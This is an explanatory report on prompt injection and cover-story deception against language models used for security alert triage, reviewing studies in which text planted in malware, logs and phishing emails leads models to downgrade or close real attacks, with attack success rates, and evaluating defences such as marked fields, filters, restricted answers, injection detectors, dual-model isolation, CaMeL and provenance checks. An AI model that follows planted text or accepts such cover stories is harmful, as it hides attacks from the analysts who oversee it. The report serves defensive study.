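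The cover story probably worked because it explained the features that had made the malware look suspicious. Real security products also watch other programs and start automatically with the computer. Choi and colleagues compared three claims in a simpler test on the same 35 programs. Gemini cleared 14 when the text described them as academic samples, 18 as authorised security testing, and 29 as a security product. Calling a program an academic sample presents it as trustworthy but doesn't explain why it would read the clipboard.

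The story was also less effective on Linux malware, where Gemini cleared 16 of 40 programs. Many of these programs resembled the malware that hijacks internet-connected devices, which few people would mistake for security software. This poor fit is a plausible but unproven explanation, because the two sets of programs also differ in other ways.

Two other models resisted the story better on the 35 Windows programs.

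| Model | Benign | Suspicious or unknown | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

When Claude kept its verdict of "malicious", it often treated the cover story as evidence against the program. In its explanations, it noted that legitimate products rarely contain text defending themselves, and it compared the program's functions with those of the product the attacker claimed it was. A cover story can therefore expose an attack, as a command can, if the model considers why anyone would have written it.

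### What a downgrade is worth

GPT-5.5 Pro gave 71.4% of the programs a verdict milder than "malicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 42.9%. Even a downgrade to "suspicious" would matter in a SOC that reads its alerts in order of severity. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day and its analysts read 370 of them, the share in Crogl's survey. If the model marks 300 alerts malicious and 350 suspicious, the analysts read all the malicious alerts and have time for 70 of the suspicious ones. Downgrading an attack from "malicious" to "suspicious" therefore reduces its chance of being read from 100% to 20%.

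Even when the models kept the "malicious" label, their stated confidence in it fell. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.07 for GPT and 0.02 for Claude. A SOC that sorts alerts by confidence might notice GPT's drop but would probably not notice Claude's.

The downgrade rates don't compare the models fairly, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs by Gemini's verdicts. They counted every milder verdict from GPT or Claude as a downgrade, regardless of that model's verdict on the unaltered program. GPT rated nine programs suspicious both with and without the added text. The researchers don't report how many of the nine are among the 35, but any that are count as downgrades even though the text didn't change GPT's verdict. So up to nine of GPT's 25 downgrades may have nothing to do with the added text. Claude rated only one program suspicious both times.

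It is also unclear why GPT and Claude gave no benign verdicts. The researchers tested no harmless programs, so they can't tell whether the models recognized the explanation as false or just rarely label anything benign. GPT-5-mini rarely gave benign verdicts in the test by Eilertsen and colleagues. An attacker would struggle to get such a model to close an alert, but the model would also save analysts little work.

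### Attacks lost without any injection

In a single-author preprint, Canale studied a stream of alerts rather than single files. The alerts come from a simulated company based on what Google has published about its own systems. The company's servers, 200 employees and their 343 devices produce about 415,000 log events a day. These include 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Detection software combines suspicious events into alerts. The language model receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as a person's role and usual working hours.

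In a simulator, the researcher knows exactly which events belong to an attack. But the logs are unusually complete, which makes the work easier than it would be in reality. Attacks are also far too common, at about 49 a day in the worlds used for these tests.

In the main run, which included no injected text, the detection software found 39 of 73 attacks and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, the smaller model, cut the false alarms to 2.7 a day but left 17 of the attacks with no open alert. Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3 a day and left 12 attacks with no open alert. When Gemini 4 could run its own searches, again with no injected text, it left only nine attacks without an open alert, but 9.3 false alarms a day remained.

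The models never cited an event that was missing from their input, so when these attacks succeeded, the models evidently looked at real events and explained them away. Canale's prompt may have encouraged this, because it included the advice that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, with examples such as emergency access, nightly backups and travel. That advice is sensible for removing false alarms, but it could also lead the model to expect the kind of explanation an attacker would want to offer. Canale didn't test a prompt without this advice, so its effect is unknown.

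Background details about people and machines, which the attacker didn't write, helped flash-lite leave more attacks open for an analyst. It left open 30% of all 73 attacks with these details and 21% without them.

### From fixed commands to an adaptive attacker

In his strictest test, Canale put the fixed commands in every attacker-controlled field of the attack's own events. They made flash-lite close one case, but it also kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and rated cases with injected commands as malicious. About 10% of verdicts changed between paired runs anyway, so the single closure could be chance. If the commands had any effect, they may have made things worse for the attacker.

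Canale then used a language model as the attacker. The model wrote text for fields such as a command line or the stated reason for an emergency login, received only the verdict, and tried again. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a debugging session that the engineering team had supposedly authorised.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
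| Closed without injection | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases, which the attacker targeted | 27 | 24 |
| Closed at the first attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 (56%) | Not tested |

Canale's budget limited the test on Gemini 4 to 28 cases and four attempts each, so the fair comparison is 37% against 17%. These figures are for the models without the fixed rules that he later put around them.

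Luck may explain part of the 56%. If each change of wording had an independent one-in-ten chance of flipping a verdict, eight attempts would close 57% of the cases regardless of the text's content. This calculation overstates the role of luck, because verdicts flip in both directions and the same borderline cases probably flip repeatedly. Canale didn't test eight attempts with meaningless text, which would show how much luck contributed.

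Some evidence suggests that the stories did persuade the models. All four successes against Gemini 4 came at the first attempt, whereas luck would have spread them over all four attempts. The stories also had some effect on a model they weren't written for, when Canale replayed them on a small open model that he had trained on labelled alerts. It closed 28% of the attack cases both without injection and with the fixed commands, but 36% to 40% with the adaptive attacker's texts, including those that had failed. The comparison is rough, because he had such texts for only 34 of the 46 cases.

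Failed attempts had no consequences for the attacker in this experiment, but they would in a real SOC. The model called the case malicious in 85% of attempts with flash-lite and 81% with Gemini 4, and each of these failures would leave an open alert containing an odd story for an analyst to find. An outside attacker also doesn't normally see the verdict, so the first-attempt success rates of 22% and 17% better indicate what such an attacker could achieve.

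An attacker may do better after practicing on a separate copy of the product. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial forensic product uses the same prompts for all its customers, so a suspect can study a copy without touching any investigation. The same should apply to triage products if the attacker's copy has the same version and settings as the SOC's.

### Why models don't check the story

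A model could compare the attacker's explanation with the rest of the evidence before accepting it, but often doesn't. Liu and Gao (2026) offer a possible reason in *Trusting the Tool*. They asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes that seemed to come from an analysis tool. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present. Others contained a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

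DeepSeek's chat model recognised 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were accurate, but only 64% when they gave false assurances. False warnings didn't mislead the model to a similar degree. It tended to look for a check that a note falsely described as missing, find it and clear the code, but when a note falsely said that a check was present, it more often repeated the claim without looking.

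The model was usually able to check claims. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each one separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The main problem seems to be that reassuring claims don't prompt the model to check them. Liu and Gao compare this to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's judgement without checking it.

In a repeat of the test on seven more models, false assurances swayed six of them more than false alarms did. The seventh labeled most of the code flawed regardless of the notes. Qwen-plus was another exception in the earlier tests, disputing false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

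A cover story works like a false assurance, because it gives the model a reason to stop investigating. Such claims may be harder to check in triage than in code review. In Liu and Gao's study, the models could see the code that disproved the note, whereas nothing in the clerk's email can show whether the IT department had planned a phishing exercise. On the other hand, the notes in that study seemed to come from a trustworthy tool, so the models were probably less critical of them than they would be of text in a stranger's email.

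Other studies of code review disagree about how well false assurances work. In *ALIBI* (unrelated to the malware study of the same name), Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) added comments with false safety claims to flawed code. They got each of four detectors to call the code safe for more than 90% of 125 flaws. But Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Thornton in which comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models.

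The attackers in these two studies had very different advantages. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker read the detector's reasoning, aimed each claim at the weakest point in it, and could try up to 60 comments per flaw. The detectors also ran on small or older models, and the strongest was GPT-4o. A general claim that the code has passed an audit explains nothing about a particular flaw, much as "academic sample" explained little about the malware. The two results are compatible if a false assurance has to address the specific reason for suspicion.

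### Prompt injection or ordinary deception?

Choi and colleagues regard their cover story as prompt injection because of how it reaches the model, but acknowledge that it works differently from a command. Breitinger and colleagues classify attacks by their effect on the reader, calling an attack injection if the reader follows an instruction and modification of the evidence if the reader believes a false claim. By their definition, most successful cover stories are ordinary deception aimed at a machine. An intruder who phones a night-shift analyst and blames an alert on planned maintenance uses the same trick.

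When an injection combines a false explanation with a command, it can be hard to tell which one worked. Breitinger and colleagues planted a note on a disk beside two photographs of rhinoceroses. It contained a false claim that the animals were triceratopses and an order to disregard the rhinoceros label. When an examiner's prompt asked for pictures classified as rhinos, Gemma replied that there were none and cited the note. It may have followed the order, accepted the claim, or both. Anyone who opened the photographs would have seen that the claim was false, but Gemma couldn't view them because its tools returned only text.

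The name matters because it suggests a defence. Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions in the data. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of DataSentinel, a detector that gives a model a small task and raises an alarm if the data makes the model abandon it. A false claim about a phishing exercise wouldn't interfere with the task, so DataSentinel wouldn't raise an alarm. To stop the deception, a person or system has to check whether the exercise took place.

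A vendor that tests only commands can truthfully report that its product resisted every injection, even if cover stories would have closed alerts. Against flash-lite, Canale's fixed commands closed one case, while his adaptive attacker closed 15. The two tests differed in the number of attempts as well as the kind of text, but a buyer who saw only the first result would be badly misled.

If cover stories are deception, it is fair to judge the model by how often an analyst would believe the same story, rather than expect it never to be fooled. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Canale tested their stories on analysts, so it isn't clear whether Gemini 4's 17% is better or worse than a tired analyst's rate.

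Even if models and analysts are fooled equally often, a model could be easier to exploit repeatedly. An analyst who doubts a maintenance note can phone the engineer it names, and one who has been fooled will probably warn colleagues. A model typically starts each alert with no memory of the last one, so the same false explanation can work again until someone notices and changes the system.

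## How far do better prompts, filters and models reduce the risk?

In several tests, defences in the prompt, the input filter or the model roughly halved how often injected text succeeded, and one combination nearly eliminated these successes for a strong model. No defence worked equally well against every kind of injected text, and some reduced one weakness while making another worse.

### Marked boundaries and sceptical prompts

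Prompt hardening is the easiest defence to set up, because the SOC only has to add markers and warnings to its own prompt. Koide and colleagues put an unpredictable identifier in each marker, so an attacker who writes a page in advance can't copy the closing marker exactly.

Pandey and Bhujang repeated their experiment on GPT-4o mini with three defences. The first wrapped each log field in named tags and told the model not to treat the contents as instructions. The second used these tags with a filter for suspicious phrases, and the third used them with a limit on the possible answers. They didn't test the filter and the limit together.

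| Defence | Average over all tasks and texts | False authority, labels | Forged structure, summaries | Forged structure, recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 17.3% | 15% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and phrase filter | 13.2% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Marked fields and restricted answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 10% |

The average includes plain and disguised commands, which a competent attacker would drop, so it makes the defences look more effective than they would be against such an attacker. Restricting the model's answers was the best defence overall, but attacks that used forged structure still spoiled 38% of summaries when it was in place.

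Marking the fields greatly reduced the risk from false claims of authority and took only a few extra lines of prompt. Against forged structure, it made no difference when the model produced labels (17% with and without the markers), and most summaries were still spoiled. A forged ending misstates what the log contains, so the model may not apply a warning against following instructions to it.

Choi and colleagues tested a more sceptical prompt on malware that posed as a security product. They used it to tell Gemini 2.5 Pro that the attacker controls the text inside a program and that any claims there about the program need verification. The prompt didn't mention cover stories, so they hadn't tailored it to their own attack.

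Gemini called 29 of the 35 malicious programs benign with the ordinary prompt (82.9%) and 15 with the sceptical one (42.9%). All 15 were among the original 29. With the sceptical prompt, it called 13 of the other 20 programs malicious and gave seven a verdict between benign and malicious. If every downgraded verdict counts as a success for the attack, the success rate fell from 88.6% to 62.9%.

Gemini still cleared more than 40% of the programs after being warned directly about the kind of evidence that was misleading it. It couldn't verify the claims because the software that prepared its input didn't check digital signatures or other outside evidence. The instruction to verify could therefore make Gemini less likely to accept the claims, but it didn't supply the evidence needed to check them.

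Neither study reports results for harmless material, so neither shows how often the extra suspicion causes false alarms. For example, the sceptical prompt might make Gemini reject genuine security products.

### Removing suspicious text

A filter can delete or replace likely injections before the model reads the evidence. Pandey and Bhujang's filter searched for suspicious keywords and replaced them with a notice. Compared with marking alone, it reduced the success rate of forged structure from 75% to 27% in summaries and from 37% to 8% in recommendations.

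The filter was less useful against false authority. In labels, the attack success rate was 22% with the filter and 15% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In summaries, the filter lowered the rate only from 44% to 35%. A false note from an administrator can use ordinary words, and a story about an autumn phishing exercise may contain no phrase on the filter's list. Adding "exercise" or "approved" to the list would catch the story, but it would also remove parts of many legitimate emails.

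Filtering can also remove evidence of the attack. Suppose an attacker puts a database attack and a forged verdict in the same web address. If the filter deletes the whole field, it removes evidence of the database attack along with the forged verdict. If it deletes only the verdict, the database attack stays in the record, but the record no longer shows the model or an analyst that the attacker also tried to mislead the SOC's software.

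The same problem arises with the clerk's invoice email. The sentence in white text addressed to automated systems is some of the best evidence that the message isn't a real invoice. Without it, the email looks more ordinary. An investigator might also need the exact wording to find other emails from the same campaign.

This loss may explain an odd result in Pandey and Bhujang's data. Plain commands spoiled 5% of summaries with marked fields, but 15% after the researchers added the filter. They count a summary as spoiled if it leaves out the attack, so the filter may have removed details the model needed to describe the attack. They don't explain the increase, and it could have other causes.

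A SOC can mostly avoid this problem by keeping the original record and giving the model a cleaned copy. The copy should show that the software removed something and from which field, and the analyst should be able to open the original. These steps don't help the model recognise a database attack that the filter has deleted, so the filter should remove as little as possible.

### Restricting the answer

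A restricted format makes the model choose from prepared answers. For recommendations, Pandey and Bhujang allowed only three prewritten sentences. An attacker then can't add a phishing link or a false contact address to the reply, because the reply has no space for one. In their test, plain commands no longer spoiled any summaries.

However, the model reads the attacker's text before it chooses an answer, and "benign" is one of the permitted answers. False authority claims succeeded in 33% of labels with restricted answers, compared with 15% with marked fields alone. With 120 logs in each condition, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

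Pandey and Bhujang suggest that limiting the model to two answers leads to more "benign" decisions when it gives weight to the false administrator. But elsewhere they list three labels (benign, suspicious and malicious), so it is unclear how their program handled a doubtful reply. A SOC should check how its own system handles one, because a program that turns "probably harmless, but someone should look" into "benign" can wrongly close an alert that the model didn't recommend closing.

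The best defence also depends on the task. Averaged over the four kinds of text, attacks on labels succeeded 8% of the time with marked fields, 11% with the filter and 12% with restricted answers. For summaries the order reverses, with 31% for marked fields, 19% for the filter and 16% for restricted answers. A SOC that chose by overall average would pick restricted answers, the weakest of the three defences for labels, though the differences there are small.

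### A combined defence for phishing pages

Koide and colleagues combined several measures in a system called InjectDefuser. Its prompt marks the page as untrusted, warns against commands and harmless-sounding pretexts such as education or research, and splits the URL into its parts so that the real domain is easier to see. The system also looks for a brand name, such as Microsoft, in the page's title and description, and adds that brand's known domains to the prompt for comparison.

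A program checks that the model's reply has the required fields and types of value. It repairs small errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation. This check addresses attacks like the police-dog message.

The researchers compared InjectDefuser with the simple prompt from their main test and with a detailed prompt from earlier research that included instructions for inspecting domains, images and HTML. The first four columns of figures show attack success rates. The last two show the share of 250 legitimate, little-visited websites that each model wrongly classified as phishing.

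| Model | Imitation pages, simple prompt | Imitation pages, detailed prompt | Imitation pages, InjectDefuser | Real pages, InjectDefuser | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
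| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

Only five of the 2,000 imitation pages still misled GPT-5 or broke its output, and it raised no more false alarms than before. The detailed prompt had already helped GPT-5 considerably, but it made Grok 4 Fast more vulnerable, so longer instructions are not necessarily safer.

On altered versions of real phishing pages, InjectDefuser reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 from 52.0% to 8.9% (20 of 225). For a SOC, that figure is more relevant than the 0.3% on imitation pages. The smaller selection of messages in this test doesn't seem to explain the difference. Even if all five failures on the imitation pages involved the message types and kinds of location used here, the rate on matching pages would be only 0.6%. Real pages vary more, and some may not name their brand where InjectDefuser looks for it, but Koide and colleagues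 didn't investigate the cause.

Gemma 3 became safer partly by flagging more sites in general, including legitimate ones. It wrongly flagged 63 of the 250 legitimate sites, up from about 16. If 900 of 1,000 reported emails were harmless and the same rates applied, almost 230 harmless emails would be kept open for an analyst, up from about 60.

Koide and colleagues didn't test the parts separately, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the prompt and how much from the list of domains. The list helps against a copy of a famous login page but helps little against a fake invoice from an unknown supplier. The system also takes the brand name from a title and description that the attacker writes, so the attacker could leave the brand out or name another one. The tests didn't include an attacker who adapted to the defence.

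The extra processing took about three of the 15 seconds that GPT-5 needed per website, and the longer prompt cost less than a tenth of a cent.

### Separate injection detectors

A separate classifier or model can also inspect the evidence before the triage model reads it. If the detector finds an injection, the software can block the text, remove it or send the alert to a person. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a commercial example. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses it together with hardened prompts and "spotlighting", its term for marking untrusted input.

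VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the safeguards for the next model, Opus 5, as a scanner for incoming content and a component that blocks harmful actions. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios.

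Only part of this protection would carry over to triage. An action blocker can stop a browser agent from sending a password to a stranger, because that action is recognisably harmful. But a triage agent closes alerts all day, and nothing about the action itself shows that a particular closure is wrong.

The scanner may recognise hidden commands but, like DataSentinel, would probably miss a cover story that contains no commands. Detecting a false story requires a provenance check, which compares the story's claims with a source the attacker doesn't control.

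Attackers who keep trying also often get past detectors. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, reported by VentureBeat in February 2026, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Researchers who revise their attacks after each failure have broken most of the published defences they tested, including many whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

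### Models trained to rank instructions

Developers also train models to give instructions more or less authority depending on their source. In a scheme OpenAI described in 2024, the system's instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above text returned by a tool. The training examples include tool results with commands that conflict with the user's task, and the model learns to finish the task and ignore those commands.

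The ranking depends on the software labelling each source correctly. Many triage programs join the SOC's request and the suspicious email into one message. If they send that message in the user role, the attacker's text gets the user's rank. Placing the email in a tool result gives it the lowest rank, but Ye and colleagues found that models also infer a text's source from its style.

The best way to pass such text to a model can change between versions. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5 and may need a different prompt. This is another reason to repeat injection tests after an upgrade.

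A cover story gives no orders, so even a perfect ranking wouldn't stop one.

### Developers' resistance figures

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results from the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Each figure is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

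| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% on a single attempt, so allowing 15 attempts multiplied the risk by ten. The comparison dates from July 2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in September. It also comes from the company whose models lead the table, although Gray Swan supplied the benchmark.

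Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released on 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so the improvement isn't uniform.

A SOC that chooses Opus 5.5 may not get that model's resistance to prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8 and plans to give verified security professionals broader access to Opus 5.5. If alert triage is among the rerouted tasks, the relevant result is the 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

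A SOC with thousands of alerts a day has a reason to use a small model to save money. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for repetitive work, in October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a clear improvement, but Haiku remains less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gives a score for robustness against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. Higher scores are better, the reverse of Anthropic's tests. Results against known attacks are also weak evidence of how well a model would resist new ones.

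Results for the same model also vary greatly between tasks. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. These tests mostly measured whether an agent carries out an attacker's instruction, and none measured alert triage, so a rate of 2.0% doesn't mean that only one cover story in 50 would deceive the model.

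The figures show real progress against injected commands, and a SOC has good reason to prefer a resistant model. But OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Injected text as a sign of guilt

Text that an attacker adds to influence a model can also be evidence of the attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated it as a reason to suspect the disguised malware. Choi and colleagues recommend treating self-justifying text in a program as suspicious by default. In their small pilot tests, contradictory details or repetitive legal padding also made models more suspicious.

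A careful attacker can reduce this risk. After models identified an early version of the researchers' cover story as an attempt to excuse the program, the researchers reworded it to resemble product documentation. The signal is therefore strongest for crude attacks, which current models already tend to resist.

Harmless material can also trigger an injection filter. A security newsletter may quote an injected command to explain an attack, and employees forward such articles to colleagues. Incident reports and training exercises contain similar text. Hidden text alone is weak evidence of an attack, because many marketing emails include a hidden line that supplies the inbox preview. Links can also cause false alarms, because site owners had placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web.

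False alarms can easily outnumber real detections when injections are rare. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails in a week, of which five are phishing emails with injected text and ten are security newsletters quoting such text. A rule that labels every email containing injection text as malicious would catch all five attacks, but two-thirds of the emails it flagged would be harmless. If the SOC automatically deletes emails labeled malicious, it would delete the newsletters too.

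In many cases, context helps distinguish a real injection from a harmless example. A visible quotation in an article about prompt injection is probably harmless, while white text below an invoice, addressed to an email scanner, is hard to explain innocently. But a model has to interpret the surrounding text to tell them apart, and an attacker could disguise an injection as a quotation in a newsletter.

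A safer rule is for injected text to keep an alert open but not decide the verdict. An analyst then has to make ten short checks on the newsletters, and the five phishing emails reach a person even if their text misled the triage model. An attacker could still exploit this rule by sending hundreds of messages with obvious injections, so the SOC would need to group similar messages and review them together.

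## How can a deceived model be kept from hiding an attack?

No prompt, filter or model stops every deception, so a SOC has to assume that some verdicts will be false and limit their effects. It can withhold permissions, check the attacker's claims outside the model, and use fixed rules to decide which alerts the model may close. Canale tested one design of this kind from end to end in his simulated company, and 102 of the 127 attacks it detected reached an analyst regardless of the model's verdict.

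### Fewer permissions

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that triages the clerk's invoice email has to read the message and look up the sender, the link and some company records. It does not need to send email, disable accounts or edit the SOC's list of approved senders. Permission to edit the list is the easiest of these to overlook, but if the agent could add a sender to it, one successful deception would also hide every later email from that sender.

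Under default denial, the software around the model refuses every tool call that the SOC hasn't explicitly allowed. The rules can restrict a call's arguments as well as the choice of tool. For example, the software can fill in the alert number itself, so text in one email can't make the agent close a different alert. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) goes further, proposing that a model that reads untrusted text should have no actions an attacker could abuse.

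A SOC can also limit how much text each model call receives. Willison describes a "map-reduce" pattern in which a separate agent reads each file and returns only yes or no, and the system combines the answers. If a SOC judged each reported email in its own call, hidden text in one email could still affect the verdict on that email but not the verdicts on the others.

Withholding actions from the model makes the response slower. When Canale automatically isolated accounts and machines based on a model's verdicts, the median time to contain an attack was 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 when a person reviewed every alert. But the automatic system contained only 17 attacks, while the human reviewers contained 32, partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks. About two of the system's 16 actions a day also affected harmless activity.

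### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Willison's pattern splits an assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it under a variable name, and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of the variable's contents. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it under a second name. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display the second variable to the user. A command hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which could act on it.

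*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a gap in the pattern. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never reads the planted text.

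The researchers' own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each result depends on. Since the address came from the notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A rule for the email tool allows sending without approval only to known recipients, and the system can ask the user before sending to any other address. Because the interpreter isn't a language model, planted text can't change how it applies the rule.

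Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI. But in the passages he quotes, the DeepMind researchers write that prompt injection is "not fully solved", because people have to write and maintain the rules, and users who must approve too many actions may start approving everything.

### The verdict is still a judgement about untrusted text

Both designs protect actions from untrusted text, but in triage the action depends on a judgement about that text. In the example of the clerk's email, the privileged model plans to fetch the email, have the quarantined model classify it, and close the alert if the result is "false positive". The hidden paragraph about a phishing exercise misleads the quarantined model, which returns "false positive".

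Willison allows the quarantined model's answer to reach the privileged model if the answer is one of a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that it contains nothing else. But a deceived model can answer "false positive", which passes this check. The controller then closes the alert and no analyst sees the attack, even though the isolation worked as designed.

CaMeL would record that the verdict depends on a stranger's email. A rule could then refuse any closure that depends on untrusted text, but every triage verdict depends on such text, so the agent could never close anything. If the rule allowed these closures, the attacker's cover story could still get the alert closed. The DeepMind researchers claim strong guarantees against "unintended actions and data exfiltration", but a wrongful closure leaks no data, and it isn't an unintended action because the SOC intended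 the program to close alerts that the model judged harmless.

Isolation can still prevent leaks and keep injected text from determining which account a triage agent disables. To make the verdict itself more reliable, the SOC needs evidence that the attacker didn't write.

### Checking claims against independent records

A sceptical prompt had only partly protected Gemini from disguised malware, so Choi and colleagues proposed having ordinary software check a program's claimed origin. If text inside the program names a well-known vendor, the software would verify the file's digital signature and compare the vendor's name with the certificate owner's. It could also compare the file's name, size and version with those of the genuine product. The model would then receive each claim marked as verified, unverified or contradicted, though the researchers haven't tested the scheme.

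In the clerk's case, a fixed rule can keep the alert open if the IT department's schedule contains no phishing exercise, even if the story has deceived the model. The rule should run before every closure, because a model that has to request the check may not do so. Liu and Gao found that models often repeat reassuring claims without verifying them.

Confirming that a cited ticket exists isn't always enough to verify a cover story. Some of the cover stories in Canale's tests cited invented ticket numbers, which a simple lookup would expose. But an attacker who had seen a real ticket could quote its number, so the software also has to compare the person, machine and time on the ticket with those in the alert.

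The record also has to come from someone other than the attacker. When an employee requests emergency access to a server, the system stores the reason they typed. If an intruder has hijacked the account, this internal record contains the intruder's words. Digital signatures show who published a program but not why someone is running it, so a valid signature doesn't rule out an intruder installing a genuine remote-control tool.

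Strict checks also keep alerts open when legitimate work was never documented. Incomplete records create more work even before triage. When Canale removed the inventory that links devices to their owners, his detection software raised 64% more false alarms.

### Fixed rules that score a model's claims

A SOC could also let the model describe the evidence and have a formula decide the verdict. In *MARS*, Hyeongjun Choi (2026) tested this on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. Choi also led the study of malware posing as a security product.

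In MARS, the model lists claims about a program and gives each a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A formula multiplies each claim's category weight by a severity factor between 0.55 and 1.5, then adds up the results. The weight is 2.2 for suspicious system functions, 2.0 for signs that the program restarts with the computer, 1.0 for network addresses, and −1.5 for signs that the program is harmless.

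If the model GLM-5.2 reports suspicious functions at severity 4, automatic restarts at severity 3 and a network address at severity 2, the score is 2.2 × 1.25 + 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.75 = 5.5. For this model, scores below 3.025 mean benign and scores of 6.05 or more mean malicious, so the fixed formula classifies the program as suspicious. If added text leads the model to also report two signs that the program is harmless, both at severity 5, each subtracts 2.25. The score falls to 1.0, and the formula classifies the program as benign.

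The formula also made all six models less accurate, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points, than when Choi simply asked them for a verdict. In a separate test, he added text resembling instructions to the evidence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the formula then missed 28 of 44 malicious programs it had flagged before, and with GLM-5.2 it missed none of 64. He changed stored evidence rather than the programs, and no attacker revised the text after a failure.

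The formula does give a SOC a decision it can inspect and change. Choi reproduced all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly without calling a model again, so a SOC that discovered a new cover story could change a weight and rescore old cases. It could also ignore every sign of harmlessness that a provenance check hadn't verified. That would remove the weakness in the example, but Choi didn't test it.

### Letting the model raise an alert but not lower it

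Under one-way authority, the model may raise an alert's priority but may not lower it or close the alert. A cover story then can't push an alert below the priority the detection software gave it. The SOC gives up automatic closure, so the model can save time only by ordering the queue better and preparing the cases.

An alert can still drop in the queue when the model raises others above it. Suppose analysts read the top 100 of 300 alerts, and the detection software ranks a real attack 80th. If the model raises 40 lower-ranked alerts above it, the attack drops to 120th and nobody reads it, although the model never lowered its priority. An attacker could try this by setting off many alarming but unimportant alerts. A SOC can reduce the risk by reserving part of each day for reading alerts in the detection software's original order.

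Detectors that bypass the model avoid this competition if analysts handle their alerts first. Such a detector can respond to what a program does, such as reading stored passwords or breaking out of the restricted environment it runs in, and no explanation in a command line changes what the program did. But a detector can be unaffected by injected text and still be inaccurate. In Choi's tests, simple rules that used no model gave the same verdicts after he added instructions or harmless-looking material, but on the full set they had flagged only half of the Windows malware and none of the Linux malware.

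### Canale's complete system

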